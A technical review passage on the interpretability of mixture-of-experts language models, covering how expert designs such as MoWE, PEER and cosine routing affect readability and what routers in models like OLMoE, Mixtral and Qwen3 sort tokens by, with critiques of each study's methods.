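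### Why did Monet and PEER score below GPT-2?

Monet and PEER scored lower than the ordinary dense model on both chess measures, even though Monet's designers had aimed for monosemantic experts. Yang and colleagues suspect the use of product keys, which make the experts' scores depend on one another, so that the experts can't operate independently. (Monet's experts also share their weights.)

They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it. One test would be to train a small PEER layer twice, once with product keys and once with a separate key for each expert. The hypothesis could explain why product keys help less than independent routing, but it doesn't explain why the dense model, which has no routing, still scored higher.

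Insufficient training may be part of the reason. If seeing a quarter of the tokens holds back the experts in MoE-X, the effect on PEER's experts should be much larger. With a million experts, as in the original PEER experiments, the average expert sees one token in 8,192. But the version of MoE-X trained from scratch still scored well above both designs, so upcycling can't account for the whole gap.

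Very small experts could also divide a property among themselves, which would lower PEER's coverage. For example, a white king may stay on g1 for most of a game, and a neuron that runs on one token in thousands would miss nearly all of those positions. However, reconstruction allows many precise neurons to share a property, and PEER did even worse on that measure relative to the dense model. Its neurons may be imprecise, or they may track things that aren't on the list, such as threats and pins.

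The test also covers only one layer of eight-layer chess models with a vocabulary of 32 characters, so it is weak evidence of how a large pool of experts would divide up the variety of ordinary text. Chess also differs from text in that as many as 32 of the 768 properties hold at once, while the argument for sparse experts depends on features being rare. GEGLU had the lowest loss but also the lowest coverage, and large language models commonly use similar gated units, so a design's ranking on this test may not carry over to those models.

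The choice of activations also matters for Monet. Yang and colleagues scored individual neurons after multiplying them by their gates, but Monet's designers claim that each pair of parts has a meaning. Scoring each pair's gate against the board would test that claim more directly. The low scores are good evidence that Monet's neurons do not correspond to single chess pieces, but weaker evidence about its experts.

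Even for standard MoE layers, the result depends on what researchers measure. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) scored the individual entries of the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream, instead of the neurons inside the experts. A language model described each entry, and the score measured how much better the description fitted that entry than others. The standard MoE model scored 0.268 and the dense model 0.375, the reverse of the order on chess. Their models also differed from the chess models in other ways, with 768 tiny experts per layer and ordinary text as training data. The two results are compatible, because neurons inside experts can be easy to interpret while the sums they contribute to are not. In a standard MoE layer, every active expert can add to every entry of the residual stream.

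## Can experts be made readable by limiting where they write or how they are chosen?

Mankash and colleagues designed Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE) so that each expert writes only to its own entries of the layer's output, called coordinates, which no other expert in that layer can change. Each selected expert still reads the token's whole vector, as in a standard MoE layer.

### A private coordinate for each expert

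If Sₑ is the set of coordinates that belongs to expert e, the layer's output on those coordinates is

y(Sₑ) = gₑ(x) uₑ(x) if the router selects expert e, and 0 otherwise,

where gₑ(x) is the gate and uₑ(x) is the expert's output, with one number for each coordinate in Sₑ.

Suppose a layer has two output coordinates and the router selects two experts, with gates of 0.6 and 0.4. In a standard layer, the experts might output (1, 2) and (3, −1). Their weighted sum is (1.8, 0.8), and both experts contribute to both numbers. In MoWE, the first expert might output 1 for the first coordinate and the second expert −1 for the second coordinate. The layer's output is then (0.6, −0.4), and each number comes from a single expert.

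The main MoWE language models have 768 coordinates and 768 experts per layer, so each expert writes to its own coordinate. The router selects 38 experts per token, and the other 730 coordinates receive nothing from that layer. Each expert combines the activations of its eight hidden units into one number. A label for a coordinate is therefore also a label for an expert, which makes MoWE a test of the expert-level claim. The design doesn't constrain the hidden units.

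The separation holds only within a layer. The model has 19 layers, so 19 different experts write to each coordinate of the residual stream, and the attention layers write to every coordinate.

### A task with 32 hidden causes

Mankash and colleagues first tried the layer on artificial data with a known structure. Each example has a 256-bit observation and a 128-bit target, both affected by one of 32 hidden causes. The cause raises the probability that a bit is 1 from 2% to 85% for 18 of the observation bits, and from 2% to 95% for eight of the target bits. To predict the target, the model has to infer the cause from the observation, without being given the cause's label in training.

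The MoWE and standard MoE networks each had 32 experts, four of which ran on each example. Each MoWE expert had its own four of the 128 coordinates. Both networks and a dense one predicted all 128 bits correctly about 6% of the time. Because the target is partly random, even a model that always identified the cause correctly would succeed only about 6% of the time (0.95⁸ × 0.98¹²⁰ ≈ 0.059). All three networks had essentially solved the task, so any difference in how they represented the causes doesn't reflect a difference in accuracy.

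The researchers measured how cleanly a coordinate represents a cause by computing its absolute correlation with each of the 32 causes and dividing the largest by the sum. This ratio, called purity, is 0.25 if four causes contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. MoWE's coordinates had higher purity than those of the other two networks.

Both routers had learned to sort examples by cause. Knowing which experts ran gave 2.97 nats of information about the cause in the standard MoE and 3.01 in MoWE, out of a possible 3.47. The standard MoE came close to satisfying the routing-level claim, but its output still mixed the causes. The task favors experts because each example has a single cause and there are as many experts as causes. A passage of text has many features at once, and there are far more features than experts in any of these layers.

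### Loss and specificity in language models

The team then trained two models of each type on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and source code. They set the dense model's width so that it would perform almost the same number of operations per token as MoWE.

| | Dense | MoWE | Standard MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 103.5M | 274.2M | 363.7M |
| Multiply-add operations per token | 133.2M | 133.4M | 137.8M |
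| Loss on evaluation text | 2.452 | 2.417 | 2.22 |
| Fit of a coordinate's own description | 0.573 | 0.601 | 0.630 |
| Fit of another coordinate's description | 0.317 | 0.162 | 0.495 |
| Specificity | 0.375 | 0.523 | 0.268 |
| Specificity after a random rotation | 0.375 | 0.384 | 0.289 |

MoWE has about 3% lower perplexity than the dense model but stores more than two and a half times as many parameters. In a ten-layer pilot, a dense model with as many parameters as MoWE reached a lower loss (2.83 against 2.96) on half the training tokens, though it used twice the computation per token. The standard MoE has about 18% lower perplexity than MoWE. This gap may be due partly to the standard MoE's extra parameters and partly to the restriction on where MoWE's experts can write.

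To measure specificity, the researchers took 1,024 unseen passages and found the token in each at which a coordinate had its highest value. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, wrote a description from the 20 passages with the highest values and rated how well it fitted the next 20. It also rated how well a description of a different coordinate in the same layer fitted those passages. If r is the first rating and q the second, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then

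specificity = (r − q)/(1 − q)

For MoWE, this gives (0.601 − 0.162)/(1 − 0.162), or about 0.52.

The standard MoE had the best-fitting descriptions of the three, but it scored worst because its descriptions also fitted other coordinates. Code made up 56% of its top passages, against 39% for MoWE, and a broad description such as "source code" would fit many of its coordinates. Specificity therefore measures how distinctive a coordinate is as well as how coherent it is. Two coordinates that each represented one concept would lower each other's scores if the concepts were closely related. The test also covers only a coordinate's highest values, so moderate or strongly negative values could mean something else.

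The scores come from one trained model of each type, with 100 coordinates from each of the 19 layers. The 95% confidence interval for MoWE's lead over the standard MoE is 0.185 to 0.333, but it doesn't account for variation between training runs. Results from smaller models are somewhat reassuring. In one layer of an earlier pair, the standard MoE scored 0.193 and the dense model 0.388. In the ten-layer pilot, MoWE beat the dense model on a related measure.

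MoWE's higher score may be due to sparsity as well as separate outputs. An expert runs on about 5% of tokens on average, so the layer adds nothing to its coordinate on the rest, whereas the layers in the other two models normally add something to every coordinate on every token. A dense model that kept only its 38 largest output coordinates would help show how much of the improvement comes from sparsity alone. Mankash and colleagues didn't train one, though they did train sparse autoencoders on the outputs and change individual coordinates to influence predictions.

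### Why the standard model scored lowest

The low score is compatible with the cleaner neurons that Herbst and colleagues found in MoE experts, because each output coordinate is a sum over many neurons. In the standard MoE, 6,144 hidden units (768 experts with eight units each) can write to one coordinate, compared with 455 in the dense model and eight in MoWE. Specificity rises as this number falls. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, but one would expect this order if mixing more units into a coordinate makes it harder to describe.

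The random rotation supports this explanation. It replaces each output coordinate with a random mixture of all of them, without losing information. The dense and standard models scored about the same after the rotation as before, so their original coordinates were no easier to describe than arbitrary directions. Of the three models, only MoWE has a layer formula that gives the output coordinates a special role, and its score fell from 0.523 to 0.384 after the rotation.

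### Choosing experts by direction

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) leaves the experts free to write anywhere and changes how the router chooses them. The router compresses the token's vector from 1,024 numbers to 64 and scales the result to length 1. Each of the layer's 1,024 experts has a learned vector of the same kind, called its centroid. An expert's score is 30 times the cosine of the angle between its centroid and the compressed token, so it depends only on their directions.

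In two dimensions, a token might be at (0.8, 0.6) and three centroids at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The token's cosines with the centroids are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, and multiplying them by 30 gives scores of 24, 18 and 28.8. A router that picks two experts would pick the third and the first, and the softmax over their scores gives them gates of about 0.99 and 0.01. Without the factor of 30, the gates would be about 0.54 and 0.46.

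Ternovtsii and Bilak describe experts mainly from their output vectors, though they argue that a reader can tell what an expert does from its centroid. The centroid's 64 dimensions have no labels. Each expert is a single neuron, as in PEER, so it always writes in the same direction. Multiplying that direction by the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final vector into next-token scores, shows which words the expert promotes most. One expert promotes "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome". This method would work just as well with an ordinary router.

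Ternovtsii and Bilak also examined the routing itself, using 15 pairs of words with similar frequencies, each with one grammatical word and one content word. The router separated the two kinds in every layer, so it wasn't sorting by frequency alone. In a single example with "bank", the river and finance contexts shared only one of four experts at the first selection.

### How little the layout of routing matters

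A companion paper by Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, compares router layouts. One selects 12 experts at once, while another selects four at a time over three rounds, recalculating the token's position after each round. All the models in the table were trained on the same Wikipedia text, and all the MoE models used single-neuron experts.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
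| Cosine routing, five layouts with three runs each | 33.93–34.72 |
| Cosine routing with a larger router | 33.14 |
| Standard linear router | 32.76 |
| Cosine routing with fixed random centroids | 35.03 |
| Hash routing (a fixed rule based on position) | 36.04 |
| Dense, same active computation | 34.49 |
| Dense, same total parameters | 29.36 |

The five layouts differed by at most 0.79 points of perplexity. In the version with three rounds, the router picked almost the same experts in each round, and successive updates pointed in similar directions. A variant that forced the updates to differ reached a perplexity of 34.05, within the same range.

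Ternovtsii and Bilak call the layouts statistically equivalent, meaning that their losses differ by less than 0.03. That margin is fairly generous, since they count the standard router's 0.033 lead over the best cosine layout as a real difference. Much of that lead came from the standard router having 5.3 times as many routing parameters. A cosine router of about the same size closed two thirds of the gap.

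Hash routing ignores a token's meaning, yet its perplexity was only 6% higher than the best cosine result. A model can therefore predict text reasonably well without meaningful routing, so good perplexity is weak evidence that routing is meaningful. The result also suggests that designers could choose a router for its readability without losing much performance. Restricting each expert to a single neuron may reduce performance more. The dense model with the same number of parameters did far better, though its feed-forward layers used about 93 times as much active computation.

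These models had only about 76 to 85 million parameters and were trained for about 14 passes over their text. When the researchers repeated the comparison of two layouts on web text, the difference was even smaller, at 0.03, but they make no claim about models with billions of parameters.

### Does rank one imply one meaning?

Ternovtsii and Bilak describe their experts as "monosemantic by construction" because each has rank one, meaning it reads along one direction and writes along one direction. But when they inspected the ten words that each of the 8,192 experts promotes most, they classified only about 15% of the experts as clear specialists and 65% as moderately polysemantic. Another 12% handled very common tokens and formatting artifacts, and 8% mapped one category to another, such as verb stems to suffixes.

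The reasoning behind the claim also fails, because every neuron in an ordinary feed-forward layer is rank one in the same sense, including the polysemantic neuron that Bricken and colleagues described. Under superposition, one reading direction can pick up several features.

A rank-one expert's output always lies along the same line, which makes it easier to describe, but the list of words it promotes may still be a mixture. The list also doesn't show what activates the expert. In 62% of the experts, the reading and writing directions were nearly at right angles, so the words an expert promotes may have little to do with the tokens it responds to.

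Another reason for caution is that the experts only partly matched when Ternovtsii and Bilak trained the same model again from a different random start. They paired each expert with its closest counterpart in the other run, and each pair's lists of 20 promoted words shared about five words on average. That is far more than chance would produce, but it doesn't suggest that training arrives at a fixed set of concepts with one expert for each.

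*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) simplifies the experts further by removing the nonlinear function from each neuron. Once the router has set the gates, the whole layer is a linear map. The linear version performed better, with a perplexity of 18.2 compared with 20.6 to 21.1 for versions with three common activation functions.

Schug nevertheless interprets combinations of neurons rather than single ones. In a small model trained on children's stories, he recorded which neurons ran on each token and with what gates, then searched for the tokens with the most similar combinations. For "dog", the closest matches included "bunny", "kitten" and "cat". For "wore", even the closest matches were fairly distant and had no obvious connection to the word.

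There is a mathematical reason to interpret experts in combination. Suppose two linear experts always run together with equal gates, and one copies coordinate 1 while the other copies coordinate 2. Replacing them with experts that copy the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 leaves the layer's output, and therefore the model's predictions, unchanged, so neither expert has a definite meaning alone. Real experts run in varying combinations, which limits when such a replacement is possible. How much it does so depends on the routing, since the experts in both pairs have rank one.

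### Pools of tiny experts

*Interpretable by Construction*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026, describes a model that combines coarse and fine routing. The model first chooses among pools of experts, each containing many rank-one experts. Up to 12 experts can run per layer on each token. Specialization by domain appeared at the pool level, without labels in training.

The author presents the design as speculative and acknowledges that it has not yet been shown to produce monosemantic experts. An expert in a biomedical pool might run only on biomedical text because of the pool's routing, regardless of what its own neuron responds to. The project also has not yet shown that an expert's function explains its effect on the model's behavior, which requires more than knowing which topics it is active on.

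The commenter who warned that experts might carry extra meanings in combination attributes this risk to the training objective, since predicting text rewards such combinations even if only a few experts can run at once. The commenter suggests training the experts to match a fixed target instead, such as a larger model's predictions.

The planned test checks whether experts run together more or less often than they would if independent. But monosemantic experts could fail this test too. Suppose one expert responds to medical text and another to Latin word endings. Medical text contains many Latin words, so the two would run together more often than independent experts would, even though each has one meaning. A better test would check whether the pair's combined effect differs from what their separate meanings predict.

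Performance at scale is also unknown. All training runs so far have used models with fewer than a billion parameters and lasted less than 24 hours on one or two GPUs. The author wants to see the design work with at least 8 billion parameters before trusting that it will scale.

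## What do the routers of ordinary models sort tokens by?

Developers train most MoE language models only to predict text, without constraints to make the experts interpretable. Researchers have variously proposed that the routers in these models sort tokens by topic, token identity, grammatical role, language, or nothing a person could name. It is hard to tell which of these a router uses because the properties are correlated. Medical articles contain medical words and Korean text consists of Korean tokens, so a router that used only the current token would still send medical and Korean text to different experts.

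### Early examples and Mixtral

Shazeer and colleagues illustrated specialization in their 2017 models with three selected experts. *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability* (Pavlitska, Hubschneider and colleagues, 2022) summarizes their specialties as the word "innovation", the article "a" and the idea of fast action. *ST-MoE* (Zoph and colleagues, 2022) reported experts for punctuation, articles, conjunctions, proper nouns and numbers. It found no experts that specialized in a language, even in multilingual models.

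Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, looked for specialization by topic. They counted how often each of the eight experts in Mixtral's first, middle and last layers ran on different parts of the Pile. The proportions were very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of synthetic mathematics problems. Some patterns did appear at the level of tokens. For example, the router always sent the indentation in code to the same experts.

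Neighboring tokens also tended to have the same expert. In the middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Since consecutive tokens are usually different, the router must have been using some information that neighbors share, even though it was not sorting by broad topic.

*RouterInterp* repeated the topic analysis on a newer model and again found that routing varied little by topic, but noted that the relevant domains might cut across the Pile's divisions. The number of experts doesn't fully explain the lack of topic specialization. *ReMoE* (2024) found roughly uniform routing across six text sources in a standard model with eight experts, but when a ReLU router replaced top-k selection, one expert in a middle layer received more than half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and Stack Exchange.

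### Routing by token identity

*OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested several possible sorting criteria on one model with 32 experts per MoE layer. It found almost no specialization by text source or programming language, but relatively clear specialization by natural language. Tokens in simplified and traditional Chinese tended to go to the same two experts, and Japanese and Korean tokens to another. Specialization was strongest by token identity. The router sent "ed" to the same few experts regardless of which word it ended, and one expert's most frequent tokens included "can", "will" and "would".

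Token identity could explain the weaker patterns too. Expert 21 received much of the code and mathematics, and its most frequent tokens included "=" and line breaks, which are common in both. Different languages also mostly use different tokens. Xue and colleagues concluded that the router ignores context. They found the same behavior in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral. They suspected that Mixtral had been upcycled from a dense model, which would mean its experts began as near copies of one another.

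### OLMoE's two measures

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, introduced separate measures for topic and vocabulary:

- domain specialization = tokens from domain D that the router sends to expert E ÷ all tokens from D
- vocabulary specialization = occurrences of token x that the router sends to E ÷ all occurrences of x

OLMoE runs eight of its 64 experts on each token, so uniform routing would send each expert 12.5% of tokens. One expert in the first layer received nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv papers. OLMoE used its experts much more evenly on general web text, and Mixtral's routing was close to uniform on every source. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute Mixtral's result to upcycling.

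An expert can have a domain specialization of 100% and still receive mostly tokens from other domains. Suppose arXiv supplies 2% of all tokens, and an expert receives all of them plus 10% of everything else. Its domain specialization for arXiv is 100%, but arXiv makes up only 17% of the tokens it receives. The vocabulary measure has the same limitation, since an expert that receives every "Sunday" may also receive many unrelated words.

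The vocabulary results are easier to interpret because Muennighoff and colleagues list the tokens. Counting only the highest-scoring expert for each token, one expert in layer 7 received 92% of occurrences of "grandmother" and 78% of "daughter", and another received every "Sunday", "Tuesday" and "Christmas". A third specialized in measurement terms such as "sq" and "GHz", which may help explain why tokens from arXiv and GitHub often go to the same experts in that layer. The expert that received the family words was among the three most active on books. Experts may therefore specialize by domain largely because they specialize by vocabulary.

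Routing also settled early in training. After 1% of training, up to about 60% of the eight experts chosen for a token were already the ones the finished model would choose. Xue and colleagues had seen similarly stable routing in their model.

### The answer changes with depth

Later studies contradict the claim that routers ignore context. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in code. The experts chosen for the two uses largely overlapped in the first layer but overlapped less in later ones. Wang et al. suspect that OpenMoE's result came from insufficient training. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) found that token identity dominates routing in the input layers, while routing in the middle layers clearly depends on context. It suggests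 instead that OpenMoE's analysis missed these differences between layers.

In OLMoE, routing in later layers depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the one it had just read. So routers may sort mainly by the current token in early layers, by context in middle layers and by the next token in late layers. Studies that examine one layer, or average over all of them, can easily reach different conclusions.

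Experts may also differ more from one another in deeper layers. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* that routers choose more decisively in these layers, and they suggest this greater diversity among experts as one explanation, citing *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue more generally that the router sorts tokens by their position in the model's internal space. It multiplies each token's vector by a matrix, so tokens with nearly identical vectors must get nearly identical scores. The matrix can also map very different vectors to similar scores, so some tokens will share experts without being similar. Experts will therefore match human categories only as far as the vectors do.

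They tested this by running solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions, written by 60 language models, through three MoE models. Solutions to the same question by different language models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, which was no more than the overlap between one language model's solutions to different questions. The content of the problem evidently influenced routing less than one might expect. But all the solutions were mathematical text, so the comparisons don't show that topic has no effect on routing.

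What experts specialize in also depends on the unit of routing. Citing earlier work, *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reports that choosing experts for each token often produces shallow syntactic specialization, while choosing them once for a whole passage encourages specialization by topic. Pavlitska and colleagues routed whole images and obtained experts for groups such as flowers and animals. *EMO* (2026) reports that its training method also produces experts for topics, whereas standard MoE models specialize by words.

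### Experts for particular languages

Language is the clearest example of a human category that affects routing in large models. Bandarkar and colleagues ran translations of the same texts through four models and compared each language's average routing weights with those for English. The differences were generally large in the first and last layers and small in the middle, where languages share experts, though this pattern was less consistent in OLMoE, which was built for English. Medical and mathematical text differed most from general text in the middle layers, but this pattern was weaker.

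Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, identified language-exclusive experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They counted an expert as exclusive to a language if it was among those the router chose most often for that language, and if its selection rate for that language exceeded a set share of the sum of its rates for all the languages studied. Such experts were common in early and late layers and rare in the middle.

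They then prevented the router from choosing a language's exclusive experts and tested the model on school mathematics problems in that language. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Language | All experts available | Early layers masked | Middle layers masked | Late layers masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
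| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 87.6 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.4 |

Masking the experts of other languages lowered accuracy by only about one point on average, so the effect was specific to the language. The small effect in the middle layers is weaker evidence that these layers are independent of language, because they had fewer exclusive experts to mask. But the number of masked experts doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy loss. English and Chinese had the most exclusive experts but lost little accuracy, perhaps because the model could use the shared experts instead.

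### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that routers specialize much less than people assume, because a small "standing committee" of experts receives most of the routing weight in every domain. They examined routing in three models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, computer science and engineering, social science, humanities, language, and business and law. The models were OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B (eight of 128 experts per token) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (six of 64, plus two shared experts, excluded from the analysis, that process every token).

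For each question, the researchers recorded the weights that the router assigned to all the experts in each layer, by default at the last token. An expert's contribution index for a domain is its average weight over the questions in that domain. They ranked the experts by this index and kept those that were among the top k in more than 80% of domains, which means at least eight if all nine are included. (A preliminary step removed domains whose routing was not distinctive enough.)

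The committee consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both average rank and consistency. Suppose candidate A has an average rank of 2 and a variance of 1.5, B has 3 and 0.5, and C has 3.5 and 1. A has the best rank and B the lowest variance, but B beats C on both, so the committee is A and B. C is left out even if it is among the top k in every domain.

Committees are therefore small partly by definition. In OLMoE's first layer, expert 49 ranked first in every domain, with a variance of zero, so no other expert could join the committee, even one the router used widely.

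The committees had between one and five members and received up to 70.5% of the routing weight. The maximum went to four experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where six routed experts run for each token. Four experts that ran every time would receive 67% if all gates were equal, so most of that share comes from the router choosing them consistently. In another layer, two experts received 46.3%, compared with 33% under equal gates, which suggests that the router gave them more weight than the other experts it chose.

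The main evidence that domains share experts is the overlap between their top k experts. Across pairs of domains, the mean Jaccard similarity (the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either) was about 0.87 in all three models. Two sets of eight that share seven experts have a similarity of 0.78, so the sets for two domains typically differed by one expert or none. Random sets of eight from 64 would have a similarity of about 0.07.

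Masking the committee in any one of the three highlighted layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and left more than a third of questions unanswered. The experts clearly mattered at that point in the prompt, but Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with masking other experts, so the test doesn't show that the committee is uniquely important.

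### How much depends on the last token?

The overlap of 0.87 was measured at one position in each question. If the prompts all end with the same cue, such as "Answer:", the router receives the same token each time, and the model must always produce a letter next. Routers that sort by the current or next token would then choose similar experts whatever the subject. Bandarkar and colleagues considered using the last token in their own study but averaged over the whole text instead, because routing varies strongly with a token's type and position.

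Results from OLMoE support this concern. Muennighoff and colleagues found that, across whole texts, the model uses clearly different experts for different sources. On web text, they found that it used its experts fairly evenly and that few pairs of experts usually ran together. Two experts that ran on nearly every token would have contradicted both web-text findings. OLMoE's committees may therefore appear at the ends of exam questions but not in text generally.

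The format of the questions probably adds to the overlap. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the most important neurons for multiple-choice text with those for free-form text in the same subject or language. The two sets overlapped by 35% on average, while sets from two samples in the same format overlapped by 61% to 67%.

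Wang, Xu and colleagues checked their result on C4, a collection of web text, using 1,000 passages in ten languages. They again found committees of one to four experts, carrying 12% to 66% of the routing weight, so the multiple-choice format isn't necessary for a committee to form. But this test covered only DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with results for 14 layers. It grouped the passages into four sets of languages, such as European and Asian, so it can't show whether different topics within one language share experts.

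The committees on web text were also mostly different from those on exam questions. The two committees shared one member in eight of the 14 layers and none in the other six, so experts from the exam committees filled only eight of the 28 committee places on web text. That is well above the one or so expected by chance, and some former members may have remained in wide use without meeting the definition. Still, the committees were not very permanent, since their membership changed this much with the data.

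### Generalists alongside specialists

A committee of a few widely used experts would not prevent the rest from specializing by topic. If two experts in an OLMoE layer ran on every token, the other 62 would share the remaining six places, and each would run on about 10% of tokens instead of 12.5%. The sets of experts for two domains could then have a Jaccard similarity as low as 0.14. Only the much higher overlap of 0.87 is therefore evidence against specialization by topic.

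It makes sense for routers to use both kinds of expert, because words such as "the" occur in every subject, while words such as "hypertension" occur in few. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) used Wikipedia articles in languages with different scripts to make its domains as distinct as possible, yet digits, punctuation and names still appeared in all of them. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that function words and question words consistently went to committee members, while technical terms were spread over many other experts. *What Gets Activated* (2026) similarly distinguishes "driver" experts for words like "what" and "how" from "domain" experts for specialist vocabulary, though its mathematics examples list "sum" and "average" under both.

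An expert can also receive tokens from every subject and still do a narrow job, as Herbst and colleagues argue many experts in deep layers do. Experts may therefore specialize in something other than subject even when the router spreads each subject's tokens evenly among them.

Experts that serve several topics may still contain neurons that specialize by topic. Zhou and colleagues scored each neuron in six models by the size of its gated contribution to the layer's output, then selected the top 6.25% in each layer for each domain. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for different domains. The difference largely remained when they looked only at tokens that occurred in all domains, so vocabulary alone can't explain it.

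Neurons important to only one domain were spread unevenly over experts that also served other domains. On average, 13% to 23% of experts held 66% to 83% of these neurons, and the router tended to favor those experts on text from that domain. Part of this link is built into the score, since a neuron contributes more if its expert runs more often. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert ran, the median correlation between an expert's share of a domain's neurons and the router's preference for that expert fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38.

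## Can a whole expert in a large model be described in words?

Two papers presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning give nearly opposite answers. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts in ordinary MoE models perform narrow tasks that can be described in one sentence, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde conclude that a typical expert covers many unrelated subjects, so only a list can describe it. Both teams studied OLMoE and had language models write and grade the descriptions, which means that much of the disagreement must come from how they tested the descriptions.

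### Single neurons as detectors

Herbst and colleagues first studied neurons, using k-sparse probing on six dense and six MoE models. Their 58 concepts include parts of speech, positions in LaTeX formulas (such as superscripts), elements of code (import statements) and simple properties of text (all capitals). They collected 5,000 tokens per concept, half of them positive examples. For each expert, they kept only the tokens that the router sent to it, trained the probes on three quarters of those and tested on the rest.

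MoE models beat dense models with similar numbers of active parameters in all four categories. The gap was widest when the probe used a single neuron. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, so size alone doesn't explain the advantage. OLMo-7B is a dense model with about as many total parameters as OLMoE, and it uses roughly seven times as many per token.

Models with sparser routing scored higher, which Herbst and colleagues take as a sign that experts approach monosemanticity as routing becomes sparser. The evidence for this trend is limited because it comes from only six models, whose average scores all lie between about 0.90 and 1.00. Mixtral, which scored lowest, also has the fewest and largest experts, and it was the only model the researchers compressed to 8-bit precision.

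Keeping only the best result for each concept also favors models with more experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, while the dense Qwen3-4B has 36 feed-forward layers. The filter also shrinks the test sets. The average Qwen3-30B-A3B expert receives one token in 16, which leaves about 78 test tokens, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer.

If the best neuron in every expert classified exactly 90% of tokens correctly, each would have about a 0.03% chance of getting 78 out of 78 right, so one or two of the 6,144 experts would have a perfect score by luck. The best of 36 dense layers with the same true accuracy would score only about 92%. Real experts aren't independent and don't all receive the same number of tokens, but the bias grows as routing becomes sparser, which matches the trend in the results. Choosing the best expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove most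 of this bias.

The filter can also raise a neuron's score because of which tokens the router selected. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are positive, a probe that always answers "yes" has an F1 score of 0.95. The paper describes balancing the classes before the filter but not after it. These effects probably don't explain all of the advantage over dense models, since a standard MoE layer also did better in the chess tests of Yang and colleagues, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

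### Labels from the strongest outputs

Herbst and colleagues then labeled nearly 1,100 whole experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran each model on two million tokens of the Pile, cut into 32-token passages, and ranked the passages by the expert's largest contribution to the residual stream at any token. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a label of 3 to 12 words for each expert, based on 20 of the top passages and the words the expert's output promoted. It then graded the label on other passages.

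Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. But both the label and the positive test cases came from the 40 passages, out of about 62,500, where the expert was most active, so the scores measure only how well the labels describe peak activity.

Many of the labels are also less specific than the bracket example suggests. In OLMoE's layer 1, about a third begin with "Mid-word", and several differ only in whether they mention surnames, technical terms or identifiers. Other labels combine things with no obvious connection, such as one ERNIE expert's label that lists the preposition "for" and digits in mathematical expressions, and another that lists pieces of taxonomic names and the Wikipedia term "created".

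A high-scoring label may not identify the expert's function. The label for one OLMoE expert, "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", scored 0.88. After examining the expert more closely, Herbst and colleagues concluded that it detects letter sequences common in those names, such as "iy" and "aw". One of the expert's top passages is a disclaimer from the finance website GuruFocus.com.

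Low scores can be equally misleading. A Qwen3 expert scored 0.30 with a label about philosophical, legal or logical propositions because the explainer had focused on examples such as Murphy's Law. The expert was active on explanations and general truths about any subject, so a broader label would have fitted better. In another case, 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", and the resulting label described abbreviations but omitted the expert's other uses, such as completing "jungle" and continuing file paths.

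### Testing a label with new sentences

To test whether labels predict what experts do, the researchers chose ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had Gemini write 20 new sentences for each expert from its label alone. They then checked the sentences by hand. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers ranked the experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised the target's score.

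In most cases, the expert ranked first or among the top eight contributors. But OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so a top-eight rank shows little more than that the router selected the expert. Selection is still informative, because a random expert would run on only 12.5% of tokens. The same experts ran about 20% of the time on sentences written for other experts.

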